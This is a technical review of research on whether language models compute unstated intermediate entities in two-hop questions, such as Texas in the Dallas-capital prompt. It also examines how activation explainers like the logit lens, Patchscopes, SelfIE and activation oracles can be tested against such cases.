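# Multi-hop reasoning and planning inside language models as tests of activation explainers

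## What activation explainers are and what an unstated state can test

Activation explainers turn a language model's internal activations into readable text. Activations are long lists of numbers, and nobody can tell what a list represents by looking at it. An explainer takes one or more of these lists and returns a ranking of terms, an answer to a question, or a few paragraphs of description. Researchers who audit models hope to use explainers to learn what a model worked out before it answered and never wrote down. However, activations also carry a lot of information about the prompt, so a fluent and accurate explanation may only paraphrase text the auditor already has. Researchers can test for this using cases where the model computes something that the prompt leaves unstated.

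### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin". Reasoning to this answer requires two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, so this is a two-hop question. Texas, the answer to the first hop, is called the bridge entity, and it appears in neither the prompt nor the reply.

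The target model is the model under study, here Claude 3.5 Haiku. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions, while the other layers, called MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, work on each position separately. An activation is the vector at one layer and one position, such as the one at the word "is" halfway up the stack. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "is" into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and "Austin" gets the highest score.

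Information only moves forward through the text, so the activation at "Fact" holds nothing about Dallas, while the activation at "is" may hold something about every word in the prompt. If the model takes both steps, some activation along the way must represent Texas. But the model could instead have memorised the completion from similar sentences in its training data, which Lindsey and colleagues call a shortcut.

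### Four ways to turn an activation into words

A lens applies a fixed mapping to an intermediate activation and returns a ranked list of words or concepts. In the logit lens, this mapping is the matrix that the target model uses after its last layer to score possible next tokens. The newer Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), identifies the concepts that a model is ready to put into words.

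Prompted explainers run a language model on a prompt that asks for a description, and insert the activation at a placeholder in that prompt. The model is usually the one that produced the activation. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) sets out a general framework for this, and SelfIE (2024) works in much the same way. Neither needs training when the target model explains its own activations.

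Other explainers are trained on examples. In LatentQA, a task that Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, a language model receives activations and a question in plain English and learns to answer the question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) broadened the training data and gave that name to the resulting general-purpose question-answerers.

Natural language autoencoders describe an activation without being given a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two models together. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the better the description scores.

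### Claims about the input and claims about computation

Suppose an activation explainer reads the activation at "is" and returns, "The text mentions Dallas and asks for a capital. The model has worked out that the state is Texas." The first sentence is a claim about the input, which anyone with the transcript can check but already knows. The second is a claim about computation, since it attributes to the target model a conclusion that the input doesn't state.

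An auditor learns something new only from the claim about Texas. The transcript contains the prompt and the word "Austin", and it would look the same if the model had memorised the whole completion. This missing information matters more when the answer is wrong. If the model had replied "Sacramento", it might have placed Dallas in California, or it might have got the state right and the capital wrong, and an auditor couldn't tell which from the transcript.

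In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction. They call information privileged if one can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by black-box means such as prompting. Texas is a slightly awkward fit for that definition, because one can ask the model which state Dallas is in. But asking doesn't show whether the model represented Texas while producing its answer in this particular run.

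Claims about the input still have some use because, as Li and colleagues note, they can show whether information from the prompt survives to a given layer or is lost during processing. Some sentences could be either kind of claim. For example, "A passage about Texas geography" could describe a state that the model computed or loosely summarize a text that mentions Dallas, and the wording alone isn't enough to tell which.

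### Checking from outside that the model uses a state

To find out whether Texas does any work in the model, researchers intervene on the inside and watch the output.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the procedure as three passes through the model. On the running example, one pass processes the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", another processes the original prompt, and the last processes the original prompt again with Oakland's activations written in at a chosen set *S* of layers ℓ and positions *t*:

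$$h^{\text{patched}}_{\ell,t} = \begin{cases} h^{\text{Oakland}}_{\ell,t} & (\ell,t)\in S \\ h^{\text{Dallas}}_{\ell,t} & (\ell,t)\notin S \end{cases}$$

The patch overwrites only the sites in *S*, and the model recomputes everything downstream of them. If the output moves from "Austin" towards "Sacramento", the patched vectors carry something that distinguishes the two prompts, but not necessarily the state. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists two problems among the main risks of patching: correlated variables are transferred together, and the patch can create internal states unlike any the model normally has. As an example of the first problem, a patch over the city name in an early layer would probably yield "Sacramento" just because it carries the word "Oakland" across, which would not show whether the model ever represents California.

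Steering is more selective. It adds a chosen vector *v* to an activation, *h* → *h* + α*v*, to push the model towards or away from one concept, where α sets the strength of the push.

An attribution graph is a diagram of estimated causal effects between a model's internal features on one prompt. A feature is a unit that responds to something recognisable, such as Texas or the idea of naming a capital. Lindsey and colleagues compute their graphs on a more readable replacement model that only approximates the real one, so the arrows are hypotheses about the real model. They estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For the Dallas prompt, they tested the hypothesis on the real model by suppressing its Texas features and activating the California features found with the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". That swap is far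 better evidence for a Texas step than a patch over the city name, because it left "Dallas" unchanged.

### What a good test requires

A case like this one tests an explainer well when four things hold:

1. The state is absent from the prompt and from everything the target model has written so far.
2. Causal evidence that does not depend on the explainer shows that the target model uses the state.
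3. The explainer cannot get the state by recovering the text and reasoning for itself.
4. The explanation changes when the state changes and the text does not.

Texas is absent from the text as long as the test stops at the word "is". A few tokens later the model may write "Austin, Texas", and the state's name is then part of the input for later tokens.

Causal evidence is necessary because a vector can contain a concept that the model doesn't use. The activation at "Dallas" may well hold Texas as a mere association while the model reaches the answer by the memorised route. An explainer that reported Texas would correctly describe the vector but mislead readers about how the model reached "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found both the two-step path and a shortcut on this prompt, so the model does use Texas here, but that is only part of the mechanism. The evidence also has to come from outside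 the explainer, since otherwise a confabulation (a specific claim that neither the activation nor the text supports) could be mistaken for a discovery.

### How an explainer can name Texas without finding it

The Dallas prompt doesn't mention Texas, but the feature swap shows that the model uses a representation of it. An explainer could still name Texas correctly without detecting that representation. The activation at "is" carries traces of the earlier words, from which the explainer could recover "Dallas", "state" and "capital". Because the explainer is itself a language model, it could then supply the fact that Dallas is in Texas and write "the model is thinking of Texas".

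Every word of that explanation is true, but the explainer would have produced the same explanation if the target model had no representation of Texas. The explainer recovered the words near a token from the token's activation, which is called text inversion, and then used its own inference to supply what those words did not contain. Inversion alone would have produced "Dallas", a harmless claim about the input. The added inference made the explanation look like a claim about the target model's computation.

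This route is plausible, at least for activation oracles. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) report in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* that about 600,000 of the roughly one million training examples for these oracles involve identifying words before or after a given position, which is practice at the recovery step. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the oracle as a fine-tuned copy of the target model, so it starts with the same knowledge of American geography and needs no extra training for the inference step. Li and colleagues showed that recovery is feasible by training a separate model solely to reconstruct prompts from activations. It did so with high fidelity when given activations from every position, but less well when given only one.

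Natural language autoencoders have some protection against inferring a state that the activation doesn't encode. They aren't asked leading questions, whereas an oracle asked "Which state is the model thinking of?" can tell from the question that the answer is a state. Their verbalizer also sees only one activation at a time, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this leaves it less able to draw further inferences than a model with the full context. They add that it cannot copy out the whole context, because explanations run to under 500 tokens and the training contexts are longer. That limit doesn't help with the Dallas prompt, which is about ten tokens long and would easily fit in an explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do observe explanations that quote sentences from the context verbatim, and they name inference beyond what the activation encodes as the most worrying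 possibility for their method. Chalnev, who independently developed a closely related method, writes in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* that its outputs are usually guesses about the surrounding context.

A logit lens is much less likely to supply the fact that Dallas is in Texas itself, because a single matrix multiplication leaves little room for looking it up. However, its vocabulary is limited to single tokens, so it can rank "Texas" highly but cannot express that the model has identified Texas as the state containing Dallas.

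The usual control is a text-only baseline, the score of a model that gets some or all of the text but no activations. This baseline is of little use on the Dallas prompt, because any competent language model that sees the question can name the state, Texas. An explainer that also names Texas may have read it directly from the activation, but the test can't show that it did.

How well an explainer compares with a text-only baseline depends heavily on how much text the baseline gets. Jakkli and colleagues asked an activation oracle why a reasoning model was about to abandon a line of thought, and put the same questions to a language model without activations. This baseline got 0 of 181 right when it saw only the few tokens whose activations the oracle received, and 51 when it also saw the user's prompt. The oracle beat both baselines, but comparing it only with the weaker one would have overstated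 what it gained from the activations, since many answers could be inferred from the prompt.

The better remedy is to test a state that the text leaves open. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, try to do this in their training questions. A language model splits a target model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the later part. The question should be hard to answer from the earlier text but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations on that text. The unstated states studied in this field differ a lot in how easily they can be guessed from the text. Texas is the only sensible answer to the first hop, whereas a line of verse usually has several possible rhymes and a sum takes some calculation. Researchers have also invented a fact and trained it into one model, and an explainer that never saw the fact could not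 guess it.

### Changing the state and keeping the text

An intervention can expose guessing from the prompt even where guessing is easy. In the Dallas example, researchers can swap the representation of Texas for that of California inside the target model, then give the explainer an activation taken after the swap. The prompt still contains Dallas, so an explainer that reads the computed state should now output California, while one that reconstructs the prompt and reasons from it should still output Texas.

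Jakkli and colleagues ran a looser version of this test. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one with a necessary quantity withheld, and collected 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that occur in the model's reasoning on both. The oracle received activations over identical tokens from runs with different prompts, and it gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases. It never correctly identified what was missing. This looks bad for the oracle only if the activations at those fragments carry information about the missing quantity, which independent causal evidence has to establish.

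Matching only the tokens at the point of reading is also a weaker control than matching the whole text. In another experiment, Jakkli and colleagues edited the target model's earlier reasoning so that the model would backtrack for a different reason, but kept the tokens under study (". Wait,") the same. In one case, the edit changed the method for checking 17 × 23 = 391 from an algebraic identity to the last digit, and the oracle's answer changed to digit checking. But the words "units digit" came immediately before the tokens under study. Across the 15 edited runs, every correct update restated a keyword from just before those tokens, so text inversion explains the updates as well as a deeper reading would.

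In the same work, however, Jakkli and colleagues steered the target model weakly towards the concept of a pirate, at a coefficient of 0.15, and the text it wrote was almost identical to the unsteered version. A language model that read only this text did not detect the shift, but the oracle did. Activation oracles can therefore detect at least some differences that are not apparent in the text. But a concept that researchers inject may be easier to detect than one the model computes while answering, such as Texas in the Dallas prompt.

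## Two-hop questions: evidence that the model computes the bridge entity

Most of the independent evidence that models compute bridge entities comes from open models with 6 to 70 billion parameters and from the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The evidence is stronger for the first hop than for the second, and researchers still disagree about whether models perform the hops in order.

### Recall of an entity that the prompt only describes

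In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, on prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The bridge entity is the singer, Stevie Wonder, and the answer is his mother, Lula. The paper's 45,595 prompts were generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and cover 52 combinations of relations.

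Their measure for the first hop, the entity recall score, is a logit lens reading at the last token of the description ("the singer of 'Superstition'"):

$$\text{EntRec}^{\ell}(e_2) = \log \text{softmax}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(x^{\ell})\,W_U\big)_{e_2^{(0)}}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the output of layer ℓ at that token, $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, and $e_2^{(0)}$ is the first token of the bridge entity's name. A higher score means that the model would be more likely to produce "Stevie" if it had to produce a word immediately from this activation.

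A single score means little, so they compared each prompt with an altered one that no longer describes Stevie Wonder. One alteration replaces the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'"), and the other replaces the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). They counted how often the original prompt produced the higher score, which would be half the time by chance. The second alteration is the stricter control because it keeps the title "Superstition", which might raise the score for Stevie Wonder whatever the prompt asks about the song.

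For the second hop, they needed to know whether recalling Stevie Wonder affects the answer. They couldn't simply check for "Lula", because the model may not know who his mother is. Instead they compared the model's output probabilities on the two-hop prompt, $p_{2H}$, with its output probabilities on the direct prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", $p_{1H}$:

$$\text{CnstScore} = -\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_{2H}, p_{1H}) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_{1H}, p_{2H})$$

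*H* is the cross-entropy, which is larger when two distributions differ more, so a higher consistency score means more similar answers. They then moved the activation slightly in the direction that raises entity recall fastest, $x^{\ell} + \alpha\nabla\text{EntRec}(x^{\ell})$, and checked whether consistency began to rise as α increased from zero. Consistency would rise half the time by chance, which they confirmed on a model with random weights.

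The table gives the highest proportion that they found at any layer.

| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song replaced | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| First hop, relation replaced | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Second hop | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

First-hop recall improves with model size, but the second hop does not. In the largest model, first-hop recall is nearly as strong under the stricter control. When the song was replaced, the 7B model passed both tests on at most 46% of prompts, compared with 25% expected by chance. When the relation was replaced, this maximum rose from 38% in the 7B model to 43% in the 70B model.

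The results vary widely around these averages, depending on the kind of question. In the 70B model, 12 of the 52 combinations passed a stricter threshold for both hops together. The paper's introduction describes these combinations as showing the pathway in more than 80% of cases, but the threshold for the combined test is 64% (0.8 × 0.8).

The second-hop test is also rather weak causal evidence. It measures whether consistency would rise or fall after a tiny change to the model's activations, so a prompt counts as a success even if the bridge entity has almost no influence on the answer. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues acknowledge that the pathway may not be the main one determining the output. But they look at one layer at a time and only at the first token of a name, so they could also miss a bridge entity that the model represents in some other way.

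### Suppressing and replacing Texas

The experiments on the Dallas prompt are more convincing because the interventions changed the answer. Before replacing Texas with California, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and the features that promote "Austin", but had little effect on those that promote capitals in general. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened the features that promote capitals and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model continued with something other than a capital.

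One would expect this if the model works out the state and the request for a capital separately and then combines them. There is no obvious reason to expect it from a model that had only memorised the whole sentence.

Some of the agreement between the graph and these experiments is automatic, though. The method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that features before that layer change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's output. They also chose the labels and groupings before measuring the interventions' effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

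Lindsey and colleagues also replaced Texas with places other than California. Replacements that were not U.S. states needed a stronger injection to change the output, and they suggest that the features for these places fit the model's mechanism for this prompt less naturally. A stronger injection is also further from anything the model does on its own, so these cases are less informative about its ordinary computation than the California replacement, which produced "Sacramento".

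On this prompt, the shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin supports the same answer as the two-step path, so the unmodified output can't show how much each contributes. The California swap does show that the state matters a great deal, since it changed the answer even though the shortcut presumably still supported "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues offer their case studies as existence proofs, and one prompt can't establish how often models reason this way. However, the finding has some replication. *ADAG* (2026), which presents an automated method for describing attribution graphs, reports that Arora and colleagues found very similar circuitry for these questions about capitals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the model first recalls the state containing the city and then that state's capital.

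### Where each hop happens

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tried to locate the two hops in six open models: LLaMA 2 (7B and 13B), LLaMA 3 (8B and 70B) and Pythia (6.9B and 12B). One of their prompts is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They concentrated on the last token of "Imagine", where the model has all the text it needs for the first hop, and the final "is", where it has to produce the answer.

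They removed prompts that a model could answer with part of the question missing, such as "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". For each model, they then collected 172 to 656 prompts that it answered correctly, and 202 to 595 that it got wrong even though it answered each hop correctly on its own.

On correctly answered prompts, Patchscopes, the prompted explainer from the previous section, decoded the bridge entity from activations at the "Imagine" position in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model, and the final answer from those at the last position in 71% to 86%. The bridge entity usually became readable at an earlier layer than the answer. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity became readable at layer 7.7 on average and the answer at layer 16.9. In LLaMA 3 70B, which has 80 layers, the averages were closer together, at 27.1 and 30.7.

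If the model identifies Lennon at "Imagine" and uses him at "is", information about him must pass between those positions. Biran and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to "Imagine" for seven layers at a time and checked whether the answer changed. They also used two methods to decode the bridge entity at the last token. Together, the three tests detected information passing between the positions in 78% to 97% of correctly answered prompts, typically in the middle layers. This criterion is lenient, because a prompt counted if any one of the tests succeeded. Blocking attention also cuts off everything else stored at "Imagine", including the song itself, so it would also disrupt a memorised link from the song to Yoko Ono.

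Biran and colleagues' other intervention, back-patching, addresses the prompts that the models got wrong. The model may identify Lennon only after the layers that could have supplied his spouse. To test this, they recorded an activation at a later layer $\ell_s$, ran the same prompt again, and wrote that activation into the same position at an earlier layer $\ell_t$. The model could then apply the intervening layers a second time, starting from the later layer's activation. This produced the correct answer for 32% to 66% of the failed prompts, depending on the model and position.

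Those percentages count a prompt as repaired if any pair of layers works, and a model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs. Biran and colleagues accept that patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows the right pair in advance. The repairs show that the models often had the knowledge to answer and could use it with more processing, but not which part of the patched activation helped. The evidence is mixed on whether prompts fail because the model identifies Lennon too late. The bridge entity appeared about three layers later in failed prompts than in successful ones in LLaMA 3 8B, but slightly earlier in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

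A more basic difficulty with the layer numbers is that Patchscopes is itself an explainer. After it inserts an activation into its own prompt, the model's remaining layers process that activation further, and those layers also contain facts about musicians. An early activation might hold "the performer of Imagine" in an unresolved form, and the model might look up Lennon only while producing the explanation. Biran and colleagues observe that Patchscopes finds the bridge entity in early layers where the logit lens doesn't rank it near the top. They regard this as an advantage of Patchscopes, but it could also happen because the explanation run helped compute the entity. So layer 7.7 may be where the bridge entity becomes recoverable, while the target model itself computes it somewhat later. For the same reason, these readings can't count as independent evidence when the explainer under test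 is Patchscopes.

### Correct answers from memory

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without computing the bridge entity. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a prompt about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984, and the answer is the United States. But a model could also guess the answer from Johansson's name, because she is American, or from the prompt's last words, "the country of", because the United States is a common completion.

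They object that earlier work, including that of Biran and colleagues, did not deal with associations between the head entity (the one named in the question, here Johansson) and the answer. This seems a little harsh, because Biran and colleagues removed prompts that a model could answer from "The spouse of Imagine is". But a model might need the question's full wording to retrieve a memorised answer, and the filter would then miss it.

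Their own dataset, SOCRATES, excludes every question whose head entity and answer appear together in any of about 4.8 billion documents from six public training corpora. These documents stand in for the training data of models whose developers don't disclose it, and the researchers also checked the approximation with Google searches. During testing, they discarded questions that a model still answered correctly without the head entity or the whole description, and cases where it wrote the bridge entity before answering. The final dataset has 7,232 questions. The Dallas prompt would surely fail the first filter, because Dallas and Austin must appear together in many documents.

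A test of 41 models measured latent composability, the share of questions a model answers correctly without writing out the intermediate step, counting only questions for which it knows both separate facts. For the two best models, this share varied greatly with the type of bridge entity.

| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6.7% | 5.7% |
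| All questions | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The bottom row mostly reflects the composition of the dataset, where 6,975 questions have a year as the bridge entity and only 166 have a country. Neither 8% nor 80% is a general rate at which models reason in two hops. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. GPT-4o reached 92.8% when it could write out its reasoning, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the low scores. Yang, Kassner and colleagues speculate that models do well with countries because facts about countries appear together, or already combined, more often in training data.

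Shortcuts strongly affect the results. Average composability was about three times higher on a comparison dataset that had nearly the same mix of questions but no protection against shortcuts.

Their most direct evidence against memorisation comes from a much smaller model, OLMo 7B, whose training data is public and available in order. They followed 110 two-hop questions for which the model knew both facts at some point in training and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the separate facts first. One question asks for the national anthem of the country where Manuel S. Enverga University Foundation is located. The bridge entity is the Philippines and the answer is "Lupang Hinirang". The university and the anthem never appeared in the same training sequence, so OLMo can't have memorised the pairing from one. Twelve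 cases are few, but they show that even a 7B model sometimes combines facts it learned separately.

If a model didn't memorise or guess the answer to a two-hop question, it probably combined the two facts. In *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for differences inside the model between taking a shortcut and combining the facts. They used masked prompts and other checks to sort questions by whether a model could answer them through a shortcut. For LLaMA 2 7B, this gave 1,878 shortcut questions and 328 that appeared to require latent reasoning.

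They applied the logit lens at the last token of the head entity, such as "Machu Picchu" in a question about the language of the country where Machu Picchu is located. They then calculated the share of the 1,000 highest-ranked tokens that also occur in Wikipedia passages about the bridge entity, Peru in this example. The share was 58% for latent-reasoning questions and 5% for shortcut questions in LLaMA 2 7B, and 61% and 8% in the 13B model. The share of tokens related to the final answer hardly differed between the two groups, so the contrast is specific to the bridge entity.

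Two interventions support this interpretation. The first lowered the scores of tokens related to the bridge entity, converted the altered scores back into an activation, and let the model continue. The probability of the correct answer fell, though less in the 13B model than in the 7B model. Tokens also related to the head entity were left unchanged, so the drop isn't simply due to removing Machu Picchu from the activation. The second intervention fine-tuned the 7B model on text that puts head entities and answers together, to encourage shortcuts. On the latent-reasoning questions, the share of bridge-related tokens fell from 58% to 27%, while the share related to the answer stayed almost the same.

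Words from Wikipedia passages are a crude measure of whether a model represents Peru, and Yang, Sun and colleagues describe their validation as indirect. But the result is useful because it doesn't depend on Patchscopes and it links a behavioural test for shortcuts to what the model represents. An explainer that reports no bridge entity on a shortcut question may well be correct.

### Answers that become readable before the bridge entity

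In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found many cases where the bridge entity doesn't become readable at an earlier layer than the final answer. If a model resolves one hop after another, it should. They tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on two- to four-hop questions from the MQuAKE benchmark. On correctly answered questions, they used Patchscopes to compare the first layer where they could read the bridge entity at the head entity's last token with the first layer where they could read the final answer at the end of the question.

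On two-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appears at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1, which is the expected order. On four-hop questions the order reverses, with the first bridge entity at layer 5.6 on average and the final answer at layer 4.2. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They say that they observe none on two-hop questions, but this is only true of the averages. Among the 258 two-hop questions where both entities were readable, the answer appeared at a strictly earlier layer than the bridge entity in 37.2%. The same share was 46.0% for three-hop questions and 69.8% for four-hop questions.

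Biran and colleagues had earlier found a hint of the same thing. At the last token, the answer became readable before the bridge entity did, on average, in three of their six models, including both sizes of LLaMA 3. The models could still be taking the hops in sequence, because they could already have resolved the bridge entity at the "Imagine" position. But the result suggests that an explainer applied only to the last token may find the answer without first finding a bridge entity.

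Liu and colleagues propose that the inversions arise because early layers recall many loosely relevant facts at each token, and attention in later layers selects among them. The wording at the end of a question could then bring up the correct answer as a candidate before the model has resolved every earlier step. On this view, the model most commonly computes one hop after another, but other paths also contribute.

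They tested whether this early recall affects the answer by damaging activations. First they ran the model with random noise added to the head entity. Then they copied activations from that run, one position *i* and layer ℓ at a time, into an undamaged run and measured how much the probability *P* of the correct answer fell:

$$\text{IE}(i,\ell) = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{patch}}^{(i,\ell)}$$

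In GPT-J, damaging the early layers had a larger effect at the last few tokens than at the head entity. In Llama 3 8B, the stronger model, the effect at those last tokens was much smaller. Early recall at the end of the question therefore seems to matter mainly in GPT-J, even though the inversion is clear in Llama 3 8B.

The inversion also has the same problem as Patchscopes. Layer 4 is very early for a model to have finished a four-hop question, so the explanation run may be completing the reasoning itself or producing a plausible entity by chance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that readings from early layers are noisy and can name common entities, such as countries, by coincidence. They repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of readings least similar to the original question. The four-hop inversion in Llama 3 8B remained, but with one version of the filter the gap shrank from 1.4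 layers to less than 0.2.

Layer-order inversion is therefore a reason to doubt that the hops follow a strict sequence, and that the first readable layer marks when the model computes something. It also makes back-patching results harder to interpret. Biran and colleagues think the technique gives the model another chance to perform the second hop, whereas Liu and colleagues think it strengthens early recall of the answer. Both explanations predict that some failed prompts will recover, so the recoveries don't favor either one. The evidence that models use bridge entities is largely unaffected, because neither the California swap nor the suppression of bridge-related tokens depends on when an entity first becomes readable.

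### Where an explainer should find a bridge entity

The best-supported case is the bridge entity Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has similar circuitry. There is also good evidence that LLaMA 2 7B and 13B represent and use the bridge entity on questions that remain after screening for shortcuts. The evidence that the other open models represent bridge entities is decent, but the evidence that they use them is less specific.

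The most promising position to look for the bridge entity is the last token of the phrase that describes it, such as the end of "Imagine" or "Machu Picchu". The final token of the prompt is less reliable. Biran and colleagues could read the bridge entity there in 25% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it answered correctly. Questions whose bridge entity is a country are much better candidates than those whose bridge entity is a year, at least for models similar to those in SOCRATES.

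A correct answer alone does not show that the model computed a bridge entity. If researchers score an explainer on every two-hop question the target model gets right, they will penalise the explainer for not reporting states that were never there, and reward it for naming bridge entities it inferred from the question. They need evidence for each question, ideally from an experiment in which replacing the bridge entity changes the answer as predicted. Very few of the questions in these datasets have been tested this way.

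## Two-hop questions: what Patchscopes, SelfIE and activation oracles report

Patchscopes outputs the correct bridge entity for about half to two-thirds of the two-hop questions that open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters answer correctly. It is hard to tell how many of these entities the target model computed, because Patchscopes runs a language model that can work out bridge entities itself. Activation oracles have the same problem, and their training rarely requires them to report intermediate steps.

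### Inserting an activation into a second prompt

Patchscopes needs two runs of a language model. Suppose a researcher wants to explain the activation at "Imagine" in "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". In the first run, the target model processes this prompt, and the researcher records the activation $h_i^{\ell}$ at position *i* and layer ℓ. The second run processes a different prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "What is the following? Answer briefly: x". When this run reaches a chosen layer ℓ*, the researcher overwrites the placeholder's activation and lets the model continue:

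$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

If the same model performs both runs, *f* usually leaves the activation unchanged. The text the model writes next is the explanation. If it writes "John Lennon", the name must come from the inserted activation somehow, because nothing else in the second prompt refers to the song.

But the second run may look up Lennon itself, as *Patchscopes* acknowledges, and one of the paper's experiments depends on such lookups. The researchers gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, prompts such as "The largest city in x", inserted the activation for "United States", and checked whether the model wrote "New York City". It named a company's CEO in 47.8% of cases and a country's currency in 51.0%, while a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) was right in 5.0% and 17.7%. This is a good way to find out what an activation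 makes available, but the second prompt supplies a relation and the second run has most of the layers needed to look up the answer, so the explainer may be performing a hop itself. A researcher who inserted the "Imagine" activation into "The performer of x is" would learn almost nothing about whether the target model had identified Lennon.

SelfIE uses a more neutral prompt. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, asked LLaMA-2-70B-Chat to summarize a message, but put five placeholders where the message should be and overwrote all of them with the activation at layer 3. They also proposed a check on each word of the resulting description, the relevancy score:

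$$\text{relevancy}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

Here *I* is the prompt, $t_{<i}$ is the description so far, and *h* is the inserted activation. The score is how much the activation raises the probability of the next word $t_i$. If SelfIE generates "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the last few words may score low because a language model would probably continue "Mount Everest is" that way even without the activation.

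For bridge entities, the score would detect an inference only if the explainer writes it out. In "Imagine, performed by John Lennon", the name should score low because it is easy to infer from the words before it. If the explainer makes the same inference without writing out the song and begins with "John Lennon", the name scores high because it does depend on the activation. The score therefore can't distinguish an activation that encodes Lennon from one that encodes only the song.

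Chen and colleagues give an example that resembles a chain of hops. While LLaMA answered a physics question about syrup, SelfIE's descriptions moved from the syrup's glittery look to its thickness and then to viscosity. Chen and colleagues don't report how often such chains appear. They did measure SelfIE on text-based games, where it recovered 60% to 80% of the information about which of two states an object was in. That tests tracking objects through a story, so it doesn't show how often SelfIE recovers bridge entities.

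### Using the bridge entity without naming it

The multi-hop experiment in *Patchscopes*, often the first result that people cite on this subject, prompts the explainer for the final answer rather than the bridge entity. In one of its prompts, "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", the bridge entity is Microsoft and the answer is Satya Nadella. The researchers took the activation at the end of "the company that created Visual Basic Script" and inserted it at the end of "The current CEO of", so that the model could name the CEO of whatever the activation represented. They generated 1,104 two-hop questions and kept the 46 for which Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, could give each fact separately.

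This rerouting produced the correct answer for 50% of the questions, compared with 19.57% when the model simply answered and 35.71% when the prompt also included "Let's think step by step". The comparison favors the rerouting because it counts a question as correct if any combination of source layer and insertion layer works, and a 40-layer model has 1,600 combinations. The step-by-step baseline also had only 20 tokens for its reasoning and answer. No whole number of correct answers out of 46 gives 35.71%, so that baseline presumably covered a different number of questions. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and say they didn't intend it to compete with written reasoning.

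For an auditor, the more serious limitation is that the output need never include "Microsoft". The result suggests that the activation at the end of the description often contains enough information to reach Nadella. It could encode Microsoft, or it could encode Visual Basic Script and the relation "maker of", leaving the rerouted run to work out that the maker is Microsoft.

### Checking a model's account of its own reasoning

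The largest set of readings comes from *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026), which uses Patchscopes to test whether a model's explanation of its answer matches what happened inside it. In one example, the researchers ask a model for the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. The model answers "Sweden", and they then ask it for a simple explanation. A second language model extracts the bridge entity from the explanation, ideally Ingmar Bergman. The researchers then use Patchscopes to decode activations at the last token of "Persona" and search the output for that name.

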